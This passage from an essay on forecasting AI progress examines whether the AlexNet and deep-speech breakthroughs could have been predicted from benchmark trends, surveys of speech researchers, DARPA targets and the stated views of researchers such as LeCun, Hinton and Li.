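AI Impacts counts one year between contests, but the first two sets of results came about fourteen months apart, and AlexNet came less than eleven months after the second. Using the actual dates lowers the earlier rate of improvement to about 2.0 points a year and raises the jump in raw error from 2.9 to about 3.8 years.

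AI Impacts acknowledges that the data are weak and describes the shape of the curve before AlexNet as entirely ambiguous. It measures a jump only when there are at least two earlier data points, and ImageNet had exactly two. The result is best read as a jump of between one and twelve years of progress, which could mean either an ordinary good year or a substantial discontinuity.

### Why "under ten years" does not mean "predictable"

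On the raw scale, no program could have passed the ten-year threshold. Suppose the Toronto team had entered a perfect classifier with an error of 0%. The formula gives

(0 − 25.8) / (−2.4) − 1 = 9.75 years

Even a perfect result in 2012, the contest's third year, would therefore have fallen just short of a substantial discontinuity. On the other two scales, a large enough improvement could have qualified, because zero error is infinitely far away. A ten-year discontinuity would have required the 2012 winner to have an error of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. No ImageNet winner got below 9.7% until 2014.

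The ten-year threshold works better for measures with long histories, such as ship size. In a century of records, ten years is a small part of the series, and a researcher can see whether the yearly rate of progress was steady. The ImageNet contest was only two years old when AlexNet appeared. A benchmark like ImageNet may also go from hard to nearly solved in less than ten years, which leaves little chance of seeing ten years of progress at once.

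AI Impacts wanted to learn how easy it is to find very large jumps in the history of technology and what circumstances produce them. A high threshold helps with that because it excludes ordinary irregularities. Predicting next year's score is a different problem. The winning error rate fell by 9% in 2011 and by 36% in 2012. Someone who had forecast 23.5% for 2012, give or take two points, would have thought 16.4% nearly impossible, however many years of earlier progress the improvement equalled.

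The two scores were too few to justify such a narrow range, however, because they gave only one yearly change and so no idea of how much yearly changes vary. In December 2011, a careful forecaster would have kept the central estimate near 24% but allowed a fair chance of a much better result or of no progress. That range would have included AlexNet's score, but not as an especially likely result, and it would have been wide mainly because so little was known about the new contest.

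### Older image benchmarks

A forecaster could have looked for a longer record in older tests, most obviously PASCAL VOC, a yearly European contest that began in 2005 and served as the model for ImageNet. It had only 20 categories, such as "bicycle" and "sheep". Its tasks included classification, which meant deciding whether a category appeared in a picture, and detection, which also meant drawing a box around every example.

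PASCAL VOC scored programs by mean average precision. For each category, a program ranks its answers from most to least confident. Average precision is higher when the correct answers are nearer the top of that list, and the final score is the mean over all categories.

The older methods were still improving on PASCAL VOC classification. XRCE, the Xerox team, reported that adding photographs from Flickr groups raised its score on the 2010 test from 61.2% to 68.3%. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that hand-designed features could still improve a lot with more data.

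Convolutional networks had little effect on PASCAL VOC at first. The whole 2010 collection contained 19,737 images, too few to train a network the size of AlexNet, which had 60 million weights. Researchers later got around this shortage by training a network on the much larger ImageNet collection, keeping most of its layers, and using the PASCAL images only to adapt it to the new categories. This method beat the best earlier results on the 2007 and 2012 tests. The jump in scores therefore depended on ImageNet, and past PASCAL scores did not show that it was coming.

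**Detection.** Progress on PASCAL VOC detection was slow between 2010 and 2012. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a blog post built around charts of benchmark scores, describes years without improvement before accuracy began to rise in 2012 or 2013. The main advance came from R-CNN, a system that picks out regions likely to contain an object and runs a convolutional network on each one. It raised the best score on the 2012 PASCAL test by a relative 30% or more, to 53.3%. A line through the preceding years would have been nearly flat, so the jump would equal a very large number of years of progress at that rate, for the same reason that Fortner's flat line for speech gave no finite answer.

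ImageNet added its own detection contest in 2013, and AlexNet's success did not immediately carry over to it. The University of Amsterdam won with 22.6%. Its system relied on hand-designed colour descriptions and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores at the end. OverFeat, a system built around convolutional networks, reached 19.4% even with outside training data. A University of Illinois entry that cited the AlexNet paper scored 1.0%.

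R-CNN then scored 31.4% on the same test after training on both the detection photographs and those from the classification contest. NEC's entry, trained on the same combination, had scored 20.9%. By the 2014 contest the best score was 43.9%. Some of that rise came from a larger training set, but Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that extra data accounted for only one to four points at a time. Someone who predicted after AlexNet's win in October 2012 that networks would take over detection would have been right, but too early if they expected it at the next contest.

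Caltech-101, an image collection from 2004, has 101 categories, and researchers usually trained on only 15 to 30 pictures of each, or about 3,000 in total at most. Convolutional networks trained on these pictures alone did worse than the best hand-designed systems. Networks first trained on ImageNet later did slightly better than the older methods. A forecaster who relied on Caltech-101 in 2011 would have had good reason to rank neural networks behind their rivals.

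CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten categories, each 32 by 32 pixels. In 2011, neural networks and simpler programs that learned their own features had similar error rates on it. Early in 2012, a convolutional network cut the best published error by more than a third. This result came too late for a forecast made in 2011, but months before the ImageNet contest. It would have given a forecaster that spring a reason to take the possibility of a large improvement on ImageNet more seriously, although it did not establish that the method would work on full-size photographs in a thousand categories.

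Networks did worst on the benchmark with the fewest training pictures and best on the two with the most. This is weak evidence for a rule, because there are only four benchmarks and they also differ in picture size and task. Still, comparing benchmarks would have been more useful than extending the trend line for any one of them, because on most of them the past scores came largely from methods that networks would soon outperform.

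### Forecasting after AlexNet

AlexNet led ImageNet contestants to adopt deep convolutional networks, which most entries used in 2013 and nearly all used by 2014. The contest also grew, attracting 24 teams in 2013 compared with 21 in the first three contests combined, counting returning teams each time. More teams were now improving the same kind of system, and they could build on each other's designs.

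The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives 3.57% for the 2015 winner, ResNet, a much deeper convolutional network from Microsoft. The next table repeats the 2011 exercise for each later contest, using only the two previous winning scores.

| Contest | Constant points | Constant proportion | Photographs per mistake | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
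| 2012 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 23.8% | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 7.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 7.1% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 1.6% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 3.57% |

The forecasts became much more accurate after 2012. The constant-proportion forecast was 44% too high for that year, but then 11% too low, 26% too high and 6% too high. The best assumption changed every year, so a forecaster would still have needed some luck to be very accurate. The 2013 forecasts also assume that AlexNet's improvement was the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts would have been more cautious, since its researchers generally wait for a second fast improvement in a row before treating the faster rate as the new trend.

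Early in 2015, a participant in an online discussion made such a forecast. He wrote that the best competitor had consistently halved the previous year's error, so the next contest should bring it down to 3%. ResNet came close that year, with an error of 3.57%.

His account of the trend was less accurate than his forecast. The error fell by 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, so it did not quite halve in any of those years. He also had more recent information than the contest results, because Microsoft had already reported an error of 4.94%, which *Deep Image* (2015) also cites. That result accounted for more than half of the improvement between the 2014 and 2015 winners. Still, he made a specific, dated forecast by extending a trend, and it turned out nearly right.

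Another participant doubted that an error of 3% would mean much, because some of the official labels might be wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five labeling mistakes, or about 0.3%. With so few wrong labels, a drop to 3% could still be a real improvement, though the mistakes would matter more as the error approached zero.

The halving rule soon stopped holding. Halving the 2015 error rate of 3.57% each year gives 0.9% for 2017, but that year's winner had an error rate of 2.25%. The organisers then ended the classification contest.

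## What did speech researchers expect?

A forecaster in 2009 could also have consulted the speech researchers who produced the benchmark scores. They knew which ideas their colleagues were trying and how much work each improvement had taken. Roger Moore, who had extrapolated error rates from hours of training speech, also surveyed his colleagues every six years, and some of them had predicted dates for future developments in the field.

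### How Moore ran the surveys

In 1997 Moore surveyed people attending Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU), a workshop that the engineering society IEEE holds every two years. He gave them twelve statements about the future and asked them to write the year when they estimated each would become true, or an X for "never" (Moore, 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*). He repeated the survey in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021, keeping the original twelve statements and adding others until there were thirty.

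The 1997 answers were so pessimistic that the workshop attendees, worried about how funding agencies would react, agreed not to publish them. Moore published them in 2005 with the 2003 answers. Before then, only the attendees could have used the 1997 answers in a forecast.

*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports the results of all five surveys. The table gives the median year for six of the statements, with the share of respondents who answered "never" in brackets. An answer of "never" counts as later than any year.

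| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Television captions are automatic and pervasive | 2010 (8%) | 2012 (8%) | 2020 (13%) | 2023 (5%) | 2025 (0%) |
| Booking flights by voice with a machine is the norm | 2007 (5%) | 2010 (14%) | 2022 (37%) | 2032 (41%) | 2030 (5%) |
| Public proceedings are transcribed automatically | 2020 (6%) | 2020 (4%) | 2030 (16%) | 2030 (0%) | 2030 (0%) |
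| A caller can talk to a machine for over 10 minutes without noticing | 2050 (30%) | 2050 (34%) | 2050 (36%) | 2035 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Most recognisers have completely abandoned HMMs | not asked | 2040 (41%) | 2033 (29%) | 2025 (9%) | 2025 (0%) |
| All twelve original statements | 2010 (17%) | 2020 (22%) | 2028 (28%) | 2025 (17%) | 2030 (2%) |

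Most of the statements depend on both how well a technology works and whether people choose to use it. Booking flights by voice is the clearest case. By 2015, 41% of respondents thought it would never become the norm, but they pointed to booking websites as a better alternative, so we learn little about speech recognition from their answers. Of the thirty statements, only the one about human transcribers directly compares error rates, and it doesn't specify what kind of speech the transcribers and the machine would have to handle.

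The respondents were also self-selected. Just under half of those at the 1997 and 2003 workshops returned the form. In 2015 only 61 people answered, despite record attendance, and by 2021 the sample was so small that one respondent made up almost 5% of it. Not every respondent was entirely serious, since one in 1997 gave 1984 as the year when the world would need no more speech research.

### Dates that kept receding

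Between the 1997 and 2009 surveys, the overall median date rose by eighteen years, from 2010 to 2028. Ten of the original statements had a median date in both surveys. Most respondents answered "never" to the other two, one of which was a joke. Six of the ten dates moved later by more than the twelve years between the surveys, including the date for human-level transcription, which went from 2020 to 2035. The date for the ten-minute conversation stayed at 2050.

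After two surveys, Moore had noticed that respondents tended to predict that hard problems would be solved a fixed number of years in the future. The most common answers were about ten years ahead in both 1997 and 2003. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

The medians and the growing share of "never" answers suggest that the field was losing confidence between 1997 and 2003. Moore judged the 2003 respondents as optimistic as those of 1997, and the average year they gave was almost the same, 2055 compared with 2056. But a few people had written in years such as 5001 and 10,000, which distort an average badly.

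A forecaster who noticed the pattern in 2009 would have had good reason to push the dates back further. The predicted date for human-level transcription had slipped by fifteen years over twelve years, and extending that trend would have implied that it would never arrive. But doing so would have made the forecast worse, because recognisers were about to start improving again.

The researchers' caution was often justified, though, at least on consumer products, where their forecasts were much closer than those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2003 Moore added six of Kurzweil's predictions to his survey. Kurzweil had expected people to create most text by speaking by 2009, whereas the median respondent said 2100 and 47% said never. He had also expected telephones that translate between languages in the 2000s, whereas the respondents said 2030. In 2021 Moore's respondents still didn't expect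 people to create most text by speaking until 2050, or translating telephones until 2034.

### The 2009 survey

The 127 people who answered in 2009 were the most pessimistic of the five groups. They expected the typical statement to come true in 19 years, and 28% of their answers were "never". Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that researchers saw progress as slow and the future as generally no nearer than in 1997. The University of Toronto presented its deep network for acoustic modelling in 2009, the same year as the survey.

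The questionnaire had no statement about error rates over the next few years, so respondents could not use it to predict a sharp fall in error. The closest statement was about human-level transcription, which the median respondent expected in 2035 and 19% said would never happen. In an earlier paper from 2016, also called *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer report that the answers ranged from 2010 to the year 5000, so at least one person expected parity within about a year. With answers spread that widely, someone was bound to be close to whatever happened, and a reader in 2009 had no way of knowing whom to believe. Knowing how experienced each respondent was would not have helped, since Moore found no correlation between optimism and time spent in the field.

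Between the 2003 and 2009 surveys, respondents became more pessimistic about applications but more willing to believe that the standard methods would eventually be abandoned. Most predicted dates moved later, but the expected end of the HMM moved from 2040 to 2033, and the share who thought it would never come fell from 41% to 29%. The median date for abandoning n-grams, the language models that estimate each word's probability from the few words before it, moved from 2100 to 2045.

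That is some evidence that the field was open to a change of method, but Moore had not asked about the component that was later replaced. The 2011 Switchboard system replaced the Gaussian mixtures and kept the HMM, so it would not have made the statement true. A respondent who foresaw exactly what Seide and colleagues would do could consistently have answered "never" to both statements about methods.

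### How the answers changed after the breakthrough

By 2015 deep networks had been beating Gaussian mixtures on large tasks for about four years, and survey respondents had become more optimistic. The overall median had fallen from nineteen years away to ten, and the share of "never" answers had returned to its 1997 level. Only two of the twelve original statements, those about matching people in conversation and in transcription, had an earlier median date than in 2009. The share of respondents who thought the undetected ten-minute conversation would never happen fell from 36% to 5%.

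Moore and Marxer suggest two causes for the change in opinion: the launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing influence of deep learning. The surveys were six years apart, so the two effects cannot be separated. Respondents mentioned the Amazon Echo and companies' claims of human-level accuracy on particular tasks, which suggests that products and announcements mattered as well as published results. Opinion changed after error rates did, so the change could not have served as a warning.

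The 2015 respondents still disagreed about when, or whether, deep networks would replace all the major components of a speech system. Half expected it by 2022, and 20% said it would never happen. In 2021, none of the 21 respondents said never, but the median prediction had moved back to 2025.

The accuracy of the 2009 forecast of human-level transcription depends on whether Microsoft's 2016 claim of parity on Switchboard counts. If it does, the median forecast of 2035 was 19 years too late. The median forecast in the 2021 survey was 2030, so those respondents evidently thought it did not count. If they prove right, the 2009 median was only about five years too late, which is good for a forecast made more than twenty years ahead.

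Moore, Li and Liao (2016) gave the public a modified version of the ASRU questionnaire in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology: What Ordinary People Think* and found lay respondents more optimistic than the experts. Most users still preferred typing to talking, and they cited accuracy, privacy and online accessibility as the main obstacles. This survey and an earlier one described in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (Moore, 2013) both appeared after deep networks had taken over, so they can't show whether the public would have predicted the change. Greater optimism also doesn't mean greater accuracy. In 1997 the experts themselves had expected dictation software on most new computers by 2000 and voice recognition to be common at home by 2007. The 2021 medians for the same statements were 2020 and 2022, respectively.

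### Levinson's argument for a revolution

The surveys record dates but few reasons, which have to be found in researchers' own writing. Some researchers had argued about the limits of the HMM long before deep networks arrived. Levinson (1995), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, describes a dispute at a National Academy of Sciences colloquium on talking to machines. When he asked how the best laboratory systems compared with people, the two main speakers and many of the participants replied that the systems were within a factor of ten of human error rates, and that the systems that eventually matched people would closely resemble the existing ones. Levinson and a few others disagreed with both claims.

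His argument relies on a comparison with astronomy. Ancient astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding epicycles, circles that turn upon other circles. Adding more epicycles improved their predictions of the planets' positions, which were even better than those from the first crude versions of the correct theory, but epicycles could not explain what moved the planets. Newton's account of forces explained the motion, and the positions could then be derived from it. Levinson thought that meaning would do for speech what force had done for astronomy. His colleagues treated recognition as transcription and kept refining that approach, but in his view a machine that could extract the meaning of a sentence would get the words as a by-product.

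Levinson also wrote that people who predict technology tend to be too optimistic about the near future and too pessimistic about the distant one. He therefore expected improvements to come "painfully slowly", but thought that human-level recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years (2035 to 2045), after a revolution in the underlying science.

The majority did better than Levinson on the points in dispute. On Switchboard, the error rate of speech recognizers in 1995 was about 50%, roughly 8.5 times the 5.9% that professional transcribers later scored on some of the same kind of material. This is only a rough check, because the participants also had easier tasks in mind, but "a factor of ten" was a fair estimate. Incremental work then reduced the error rate to 16.1% by 2004, so progress was not painfully slow. The 2011 system also resembled its predecessors in most respects.

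Levinson was right that refinement might stop well short of the goal, as it apparently did after 2004. He compared the risk to climbing a tree to reach the moon, where the early progress is real but ends at the top of the tree. But his remedy was wrong for the breakthrough that came, because the deep network transcribed better without extracting any meaning. Fortner made the same mistake in 2010. Makhoul and Schwartz, in one of the papers Levinson was criticising, discussed neural networks as a newer method that might help.

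Other researchers were more doubtful about networks. In his timeline of the field, Moore recalls Dennis Klatt of MIT telling him in 1987 that connectionism, then the name for work on neural networks, was not going to lead to anything. In the mid-1990s Fred Jelinek, who had helped introduce HMMs to speech recognition, thought they were quite probably like the wheel, already perfect for their task. In the same period Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan complained that pursuing only approaches that lowered the word error rate often suppressed innovation. Their complaint fits the 2011 comparison, in which a network with a single hidden layer did worse than the Gaussian mixtures.

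### DARPA's targets

The targets of DARPA's EARS programme are the closest thing to numerical predictions from before the breakthrough. When the programme began, Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reported that DARPA wanted to cut the error rate on conversational speech by a factor of five within five years. Phil Woodland of Cambridge University listed the yearly targets in a presentation to the other participating teams (Woodland, 2004, *EARS STT Overview*). DARPA measured progress on a fixed set of recordings and kept the correct transcripts secret, so scores from different years are comparable.

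| Year | Target for telephone speech | Processing time allowed | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (starting point) | | unlimited | 27.8% |
| 2003 | 22.2% | unlimited | 17.4% |
| 2004 | 15.6% | 20 times the recording's length | 13.5% |
| 2005 | 10.0% | 10 times the recording's length | programme cancelled |
| 2007 | 5.6% | the recording's length | programme cancelled |

The 2004 result comes from the BBN and LIMSI system, which met the time limit. The targets for broadcasts were similar, falling from 18.0% to 6.0% by 2005. The best 2003 system beat its target there too, with 12.3% against a target of 14.4%.

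These targets required the error to fall by about 27% a year, compared with an average of 12% a year between 1995 and 2004. DARPA tied its decisions about continuing the programme to them, so they were conditions for funding rather than estimates of what was likely. Woodland called the targets after 2004 "extremely challenging".

The EARS targets also contrast oddly with the surveys. The target for 2007 was an error rate of 5.6%, slightly below the 5.9% that Microsoft later measured for professional transcribers on other telephone calls. But the median respondent to Moore's second survey expected recognition to match human transcribers in 2030. The EARS teams held a workshop on St Thomas in December 2003, immediately after the ASRU meeting where Moore collected those answers, so some researchers presumably attended both.

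According to Moore, the prevailing view at a large European speech conference that September was that current approaches were running out of steam. Those approaches had just cut the error rate on DARPA's fixed test by more than a third, and they cut it by another fifth the following year. Progress on telephone speech then slowed for six years, as the pessimists had expected. The slowdown began at about the time DARPA cancelled EARS, in March 2005, about halfway through the programme's term. Its manager had retired in December 2004. The loss of money, new recordings and yearly tests may therefore explain some of the slowdown, along with the limits of Gaussian mixtures.

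If the teams had kept cutting the error rate by about 22% a year, as they did from 2003 to 2004, they would have reached 6.3% in 2007, close to the target. But that pace would have been difficult to sustain, since part of it came from a tenfold increase in training data that nobody could easily repeat, and the time limits were about to become much stricter. Recognisers reached similar error rates about ten years late, on different recordings and with deep networks, which were not part of the plan.

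### The research roadmap of 2007

In November 2006 and February 2007, the US government's Disruptive Technology Office brought researchers together to identify promising and underfunded directions that could lead to major changes of approach. Baker, Deng and colleagues wrote the report on speech, *Historical Development and Future Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding*. IEEE Signal Processing Magazine published an updated version in two parts, *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* in May 2009 and *Updated MINDS Report on Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 2* in July 2009. The report is probably the best record of what leading speech researchers thought worth trying just before the breakthrough.

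The 2007 report proposes six "grand challenges", each meant to take three to five years:

- coping with everyday noise, accents and microphones
- moving quickly to new languages
- learning continuously after deployment
- noticing when a word is unfamiliar
- borrowing methods from the human brain
- understanding spoken passages as well as a child in the first to third grade

None of the six descriptions includes a target error rate or mentions neural networks. Neural networks do appear in the report's history of the field, as a source of additional sound measurements and as one of several ways to train a recogniser.

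Baker and colleagues were nevertheless right about several things that later mattered. They wrote that more training data was the best proven way to improve a recogniser and that performance had not yet levelled off. Fortner claimed the opposite three years later. They mentioned a project to collect a million hours of speech, which was within the range Moore had calculated was needed to bring errors close to zero. They also warned that processors would gain speed mainly by doing many calculations at once, and that speech researchers had largely ignored this. Their example was searching for the most probable sentence, not training networks.

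They were also right that the HMM represents speech poorly over longer stretches of time, because it treats each short window of sound as independent of its neighbours once the state is known. The 2011 network eased this problem by taking several neighbouring windows as input together.

But Baker and colleagues expected the improvement to come from other methods. They described two families, one that modelled how sounds flow into each other as a person speaks and another that compared new speech directly with stored examples. The hidden trajectory model, which the Toronto network narrowly beat on TIMIT in 2009, belongs to the first family. Li Deng, who co-wrote the 2007 report, had worked on such models since the 1990s. In 2012 he was a co-author, with Hinton, of the joint review that described how deep networks had overtaken Gaussian mixtures.

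## What did vision and neural-network researchers expect?

Nobody seems to have surveyed vision researchers as Moore surveyed speech researchers, so a forecaster in 2011 would have had to piece together their opinions from papers, talks and decisions about what to work on. The best evidence is a prediction written down before October 2012, because it can be compared with what happened. Spending years on an idea shows that a researcher took it seriously, but not what odds they gave it. Later recollections are plentiful but less reliable.

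### Karpathy's estimate

In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, thought that programs' accuracy on CIFAR-10's tiny test pictures would be hard to raise above 80%, but that it might reach 85% to 90%. The best program at the time labelled about 80% of the pictures correctly. To find out how well a person would do, Karpathy labelled 400 of them himself and got about 94% right.

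His main reason was a shortage of training data. He looked at the training pictures nearest to various test pictures and concluded that 50,000 examples were too few to cover everything in the test. He added that the upper end of his range depended on how wrong he was about this.

In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues mention a four-layer convolutional network with 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, near the top of the range Karpathy predicted. By 2015 the best programs had reached 95%. Their error rate had fallen by three-quarters, whereas Karpathy had expected it to fall by half at most, and he added a note to his post calling the prediction "way off".

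Karpathy's forecast is hard to score because he gave no date. A forecast of between 85% and 90% by the end of 2012 would have been right, but programs passed 90% on that collection within four years, so the range was wrong as a limit. His own score of 94% should have made him more cautious about naming a limit, since it showed that the pictures contained enough information to reach that accuracy.

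Researchers also knew they could enlarge a small training set by adding slightly distorted copies of its images. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) listed results in which this cut a convolutional network's error on handwritten digits from 0.70% to 0.49%.

### The argument for depth

Yann LeCun had developed convolutional networks at Bell Labs and used them there to read handwriting on bank cheques. In their 2007 chapter, he and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal argued that support vector machines could not take computer vision much further. With the usual settings, a support vector machine compares a new picture with stored training pictures and adds up the matches. Theorems showed that this method could approximate any function given enough stored examples, but Bengio and LeCun argued that the number needed could be hopelessly large.

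LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, illustrated the point with a circuit that decides whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If the circuit can combine the bits in pairs, layer after layer, it needs one gate fewer than there are bits. With only two layers, the number of gates grows exponentially with the number of bits. For 20 bits, the first circuit needs 19 gates and the second needs more than half a million.

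The mathematics shows that some functions need depth, but not that recognising a cat is one of them. The chapter relied on experiments for that. The most striking experiment used NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories, taken with a pair of cameras. On the version with cluttered backgrounds, a support vector machine had an error rate of 43.3% and a convolutional network 7.2%.

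Vision researchers had good reason to doubt that this applied to ordinary photographs. The support vector machine had received raw pixels, whereas vision researchers gave theirs hand-designed features such as SIFT. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that such features would reduce the problem but require human labour, and chose to leave them out. So the experiment showed that learned features worked better than raw pixels. The network also depended heavily on the second camera, and photographs on the web usually show a scene from only one viewpoint. In LeCun's slides, the network's error rose from 7.8% to 20.8% when it received only one image of each scene.

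Still, five years before AlexNet, the chapter identified the kinds of methods later used in both breakthroughs. It named two approaches that had succeeded in training deep networks: ordinary training of convolutional networks on labelled examples, and layer-by-layer pre-training without labels. AlexNet used the first, and the early speech networks used the second.

The same reader might have bet on the wrong deep-learning method for images, because Bengio and LeCun were most excited about pre-training. LeCun still was in October 2012. The abstract of his talk at the Florence conference, *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (2012), emphasises learning without labels. At the same conference, Krizhevsky presented a network trained entirely on labelled photographs.

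### What LeCun committed himself to

The chapter doesn't predict when improvements will come or how large they will be. It calls research on deep architectures "in its infancy" and expects better training methods to be discovered. LeCun's talks were blunter but no more specific. In course slides from 2006, he told students that support vector machines and other shallow methods "won't take us there", with a warning that he was speculating. In December 2007, he wrote that deep systems would "ultimately" handle vision, speech and language. *End-to-End Learning* (LeCun, 2008) repeats the line about shallow methods almost word for word.

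None of these statements would have been false if support vector machines had stayed ahead until 2030, so they were little help in predicting when the change would come. In 2008, even a forecaster who was 90% sure that LeCun was right might have thought the change equally likely to come in any of the next thirty years. She would then have given it a 3% chance in any one year, and a 12% chance of coming from 2009 to 2012.

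LeCun came closest to a usable forecast when he described the conditions under which his networks worked. In his 2007 slides, he wrote that convolutional networks already recognised objects very well when there were few categories and many training examples. In *Deep Learning* (2008), his slides for a recognition workshop that May, he wrote that deep networks trained on labels beat shallow methods when examples were abundant but did less well when they were scarce. This implies that convolutional networks should overtake the older methods once somebody labelled enough photographs, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, appeared in 2009.

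However, it was unclear whether ImageNet met the condition. The cluttered NORB collection had about 49,000 training examples per category, although many were altered copies of the same few toys. The ImageNet challenge had roughly 1,200 photographs for each of its 1,000 categories. The collection was large, but it had many categories rather than "few", and LeCun had not said how many examples per category would be enough.

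### Li's bet and Toronto's entry

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet image dataset, took a large risk in building it. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring people online to do small tasks, cut this to two years, but the laboratory nearly ran out of money during that time.

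Li's persistence is good evidence that she believed larger collections would improve image recognition, but it shows little about how likely she thought success was. A project with a small chance of transforming a field can be worth two years' work. In 2022 she called the project "a high-risk move".

Li was also betting on data rather than on any particular method. Her team was hardly thinking about neural networks, and she was incredulous when one won in 2012 because she had considered them obsolete. By then she had begun to doubt the project. The 2011 winner had barely improved on the 2010 winner, and she recalls in her memoir that "it was time to start wondering if we'd lost". In December 2011, ten months before the result that vindicated her, Li might therefore have given a more pessimistic forecast than in 2007.

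Entering the contest took less foresight from the Toronto group than it might seem, because the group could already measure its network's performance. The organisers had released the correct labels for the 2010 test, so Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton ran most of their experiments on it. Their network's top-5 error there was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner. If they had a similar score before the 2012 deadline, as seems likely, they had good reason to expect to win. But the score was not public, so it would not have helped an outside forecaster.

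Starting the work took more faith than submitting it, though it needed only modest resources by Li's standards. The final network trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Hinton's group had used such cards for speech recognition in 2009. According to a New Yorker article that Understanding AI quotes, he was surprised by how good the results were, and he told about a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards.

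Hinton had championed neural networks for decades, but the size of the first major success still surprised him, which matters for judging his foresight.

### What they said afterwards

Ten years after AlexNet, Hinton told VentureBeat that he and others had been "convinced this had to be the future". LeCun said he had had "very little doubt that eventually" people would adopt techniques like those he had developed in the 1980s and 1990s.

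In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, traced well-known predictions of human-level AI to their sources and found that people often exaggerate them. For example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

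Later corrections can be just as hard to verify. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and long afterwards described his view at the time as "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so he could not tell whether Minsky remembered correctly.

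LeCun's recollection matches his slides from 2006 to 2008, which express the same confidence and also give no date. Hinton's recollection largely matches the earlier record too. The 2007 chapter borrows his scheme for sorting research strategies into "defeatism", "denial" and "optimism", with support vector machines among the first two. But neither man's recollection of a long-run belief amounts to a forecast for 2012. In the same interview, Hinton said he had expected the progress that neural networks made in machine translation in 2014 to take many more years. He described the decade's success as beyond his wildest dreams.

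People also disagree about how much support convolutional networks had before 2012. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later wrote that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken them until that year's contest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group also built such networks, calls this misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, because they had already won a prominent contest in 2011. Both he and the researchers he criticised had their own credit to defend.

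Accounts of the field's attitude to data also conflict. Li said in 2024 that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", but the 2012 AlexNet paper says that researchers had widely recognised the shortcomings of small image collections. The paper deserves more weight because it was written closer to the time, although researchers could have recognised the shortage without being willing to spend two years fixing it.

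### Telling one confident minority from another

An outsider in 2008 would have found several groups of confident dissenters. Stephen Levinson had told speech researchers in the 1990s that their approach was fundamentally limited and that a revolution would have to come from the study of meaning. Bengio and LeCun made a similar criticism of support vector machines. Levinson, like Bengio and LeCun, had a theoretical argument and thought little of the mainstream's steady progress, but the study of meaning played no part in the deep-learning breakthroughs that followed.

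Earlier AI researchers had been confident too, and some had given dates. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive growth in science by 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. An outsider who knew this history had reason to discount enthusiasm, especially about neural networks, which had already fallen out of favour twice, by the 1970s and again after their revival in the 1980s.

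Counting supporters would not have helped much, because the three neural-network researchers had spent years persuading one another and their forecasts were not independent. LeCun had worked under Hinton in Toronto, and the 2007 chapter acknowledges numerous discussions with Hinton, which a Canadian research programme made possible. Muehlhauser found a similar problem in one collection of AI forecasts. About 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups of people, so their agreement was weaker evidence than their number suggested.

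Unlike Levinson, LeCun had working systems. His networks had at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States, and he could name conditions in which they worked well or badly. Other people could build them too. In a 2007 slide, he answered the complaint that "Only Yann can do it" by pointing to a programmer who had published his own version online. An outsider in 2008 could have used this evidence to rank LeCun's claims above Levinson's.

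However, the same checks would have been misleading about timing. LeCun's networks were already reading cheques in the mid-1990s, and an outsider might reasonably have expected them to work on photographs soon. But when researchers tried larger and more complex images, the results were poor, and some left the field. Working systems were a reason to believe in the method, but they didn't show when it would succeed on photographs, since they existed more than fifteen years before AlexNet.

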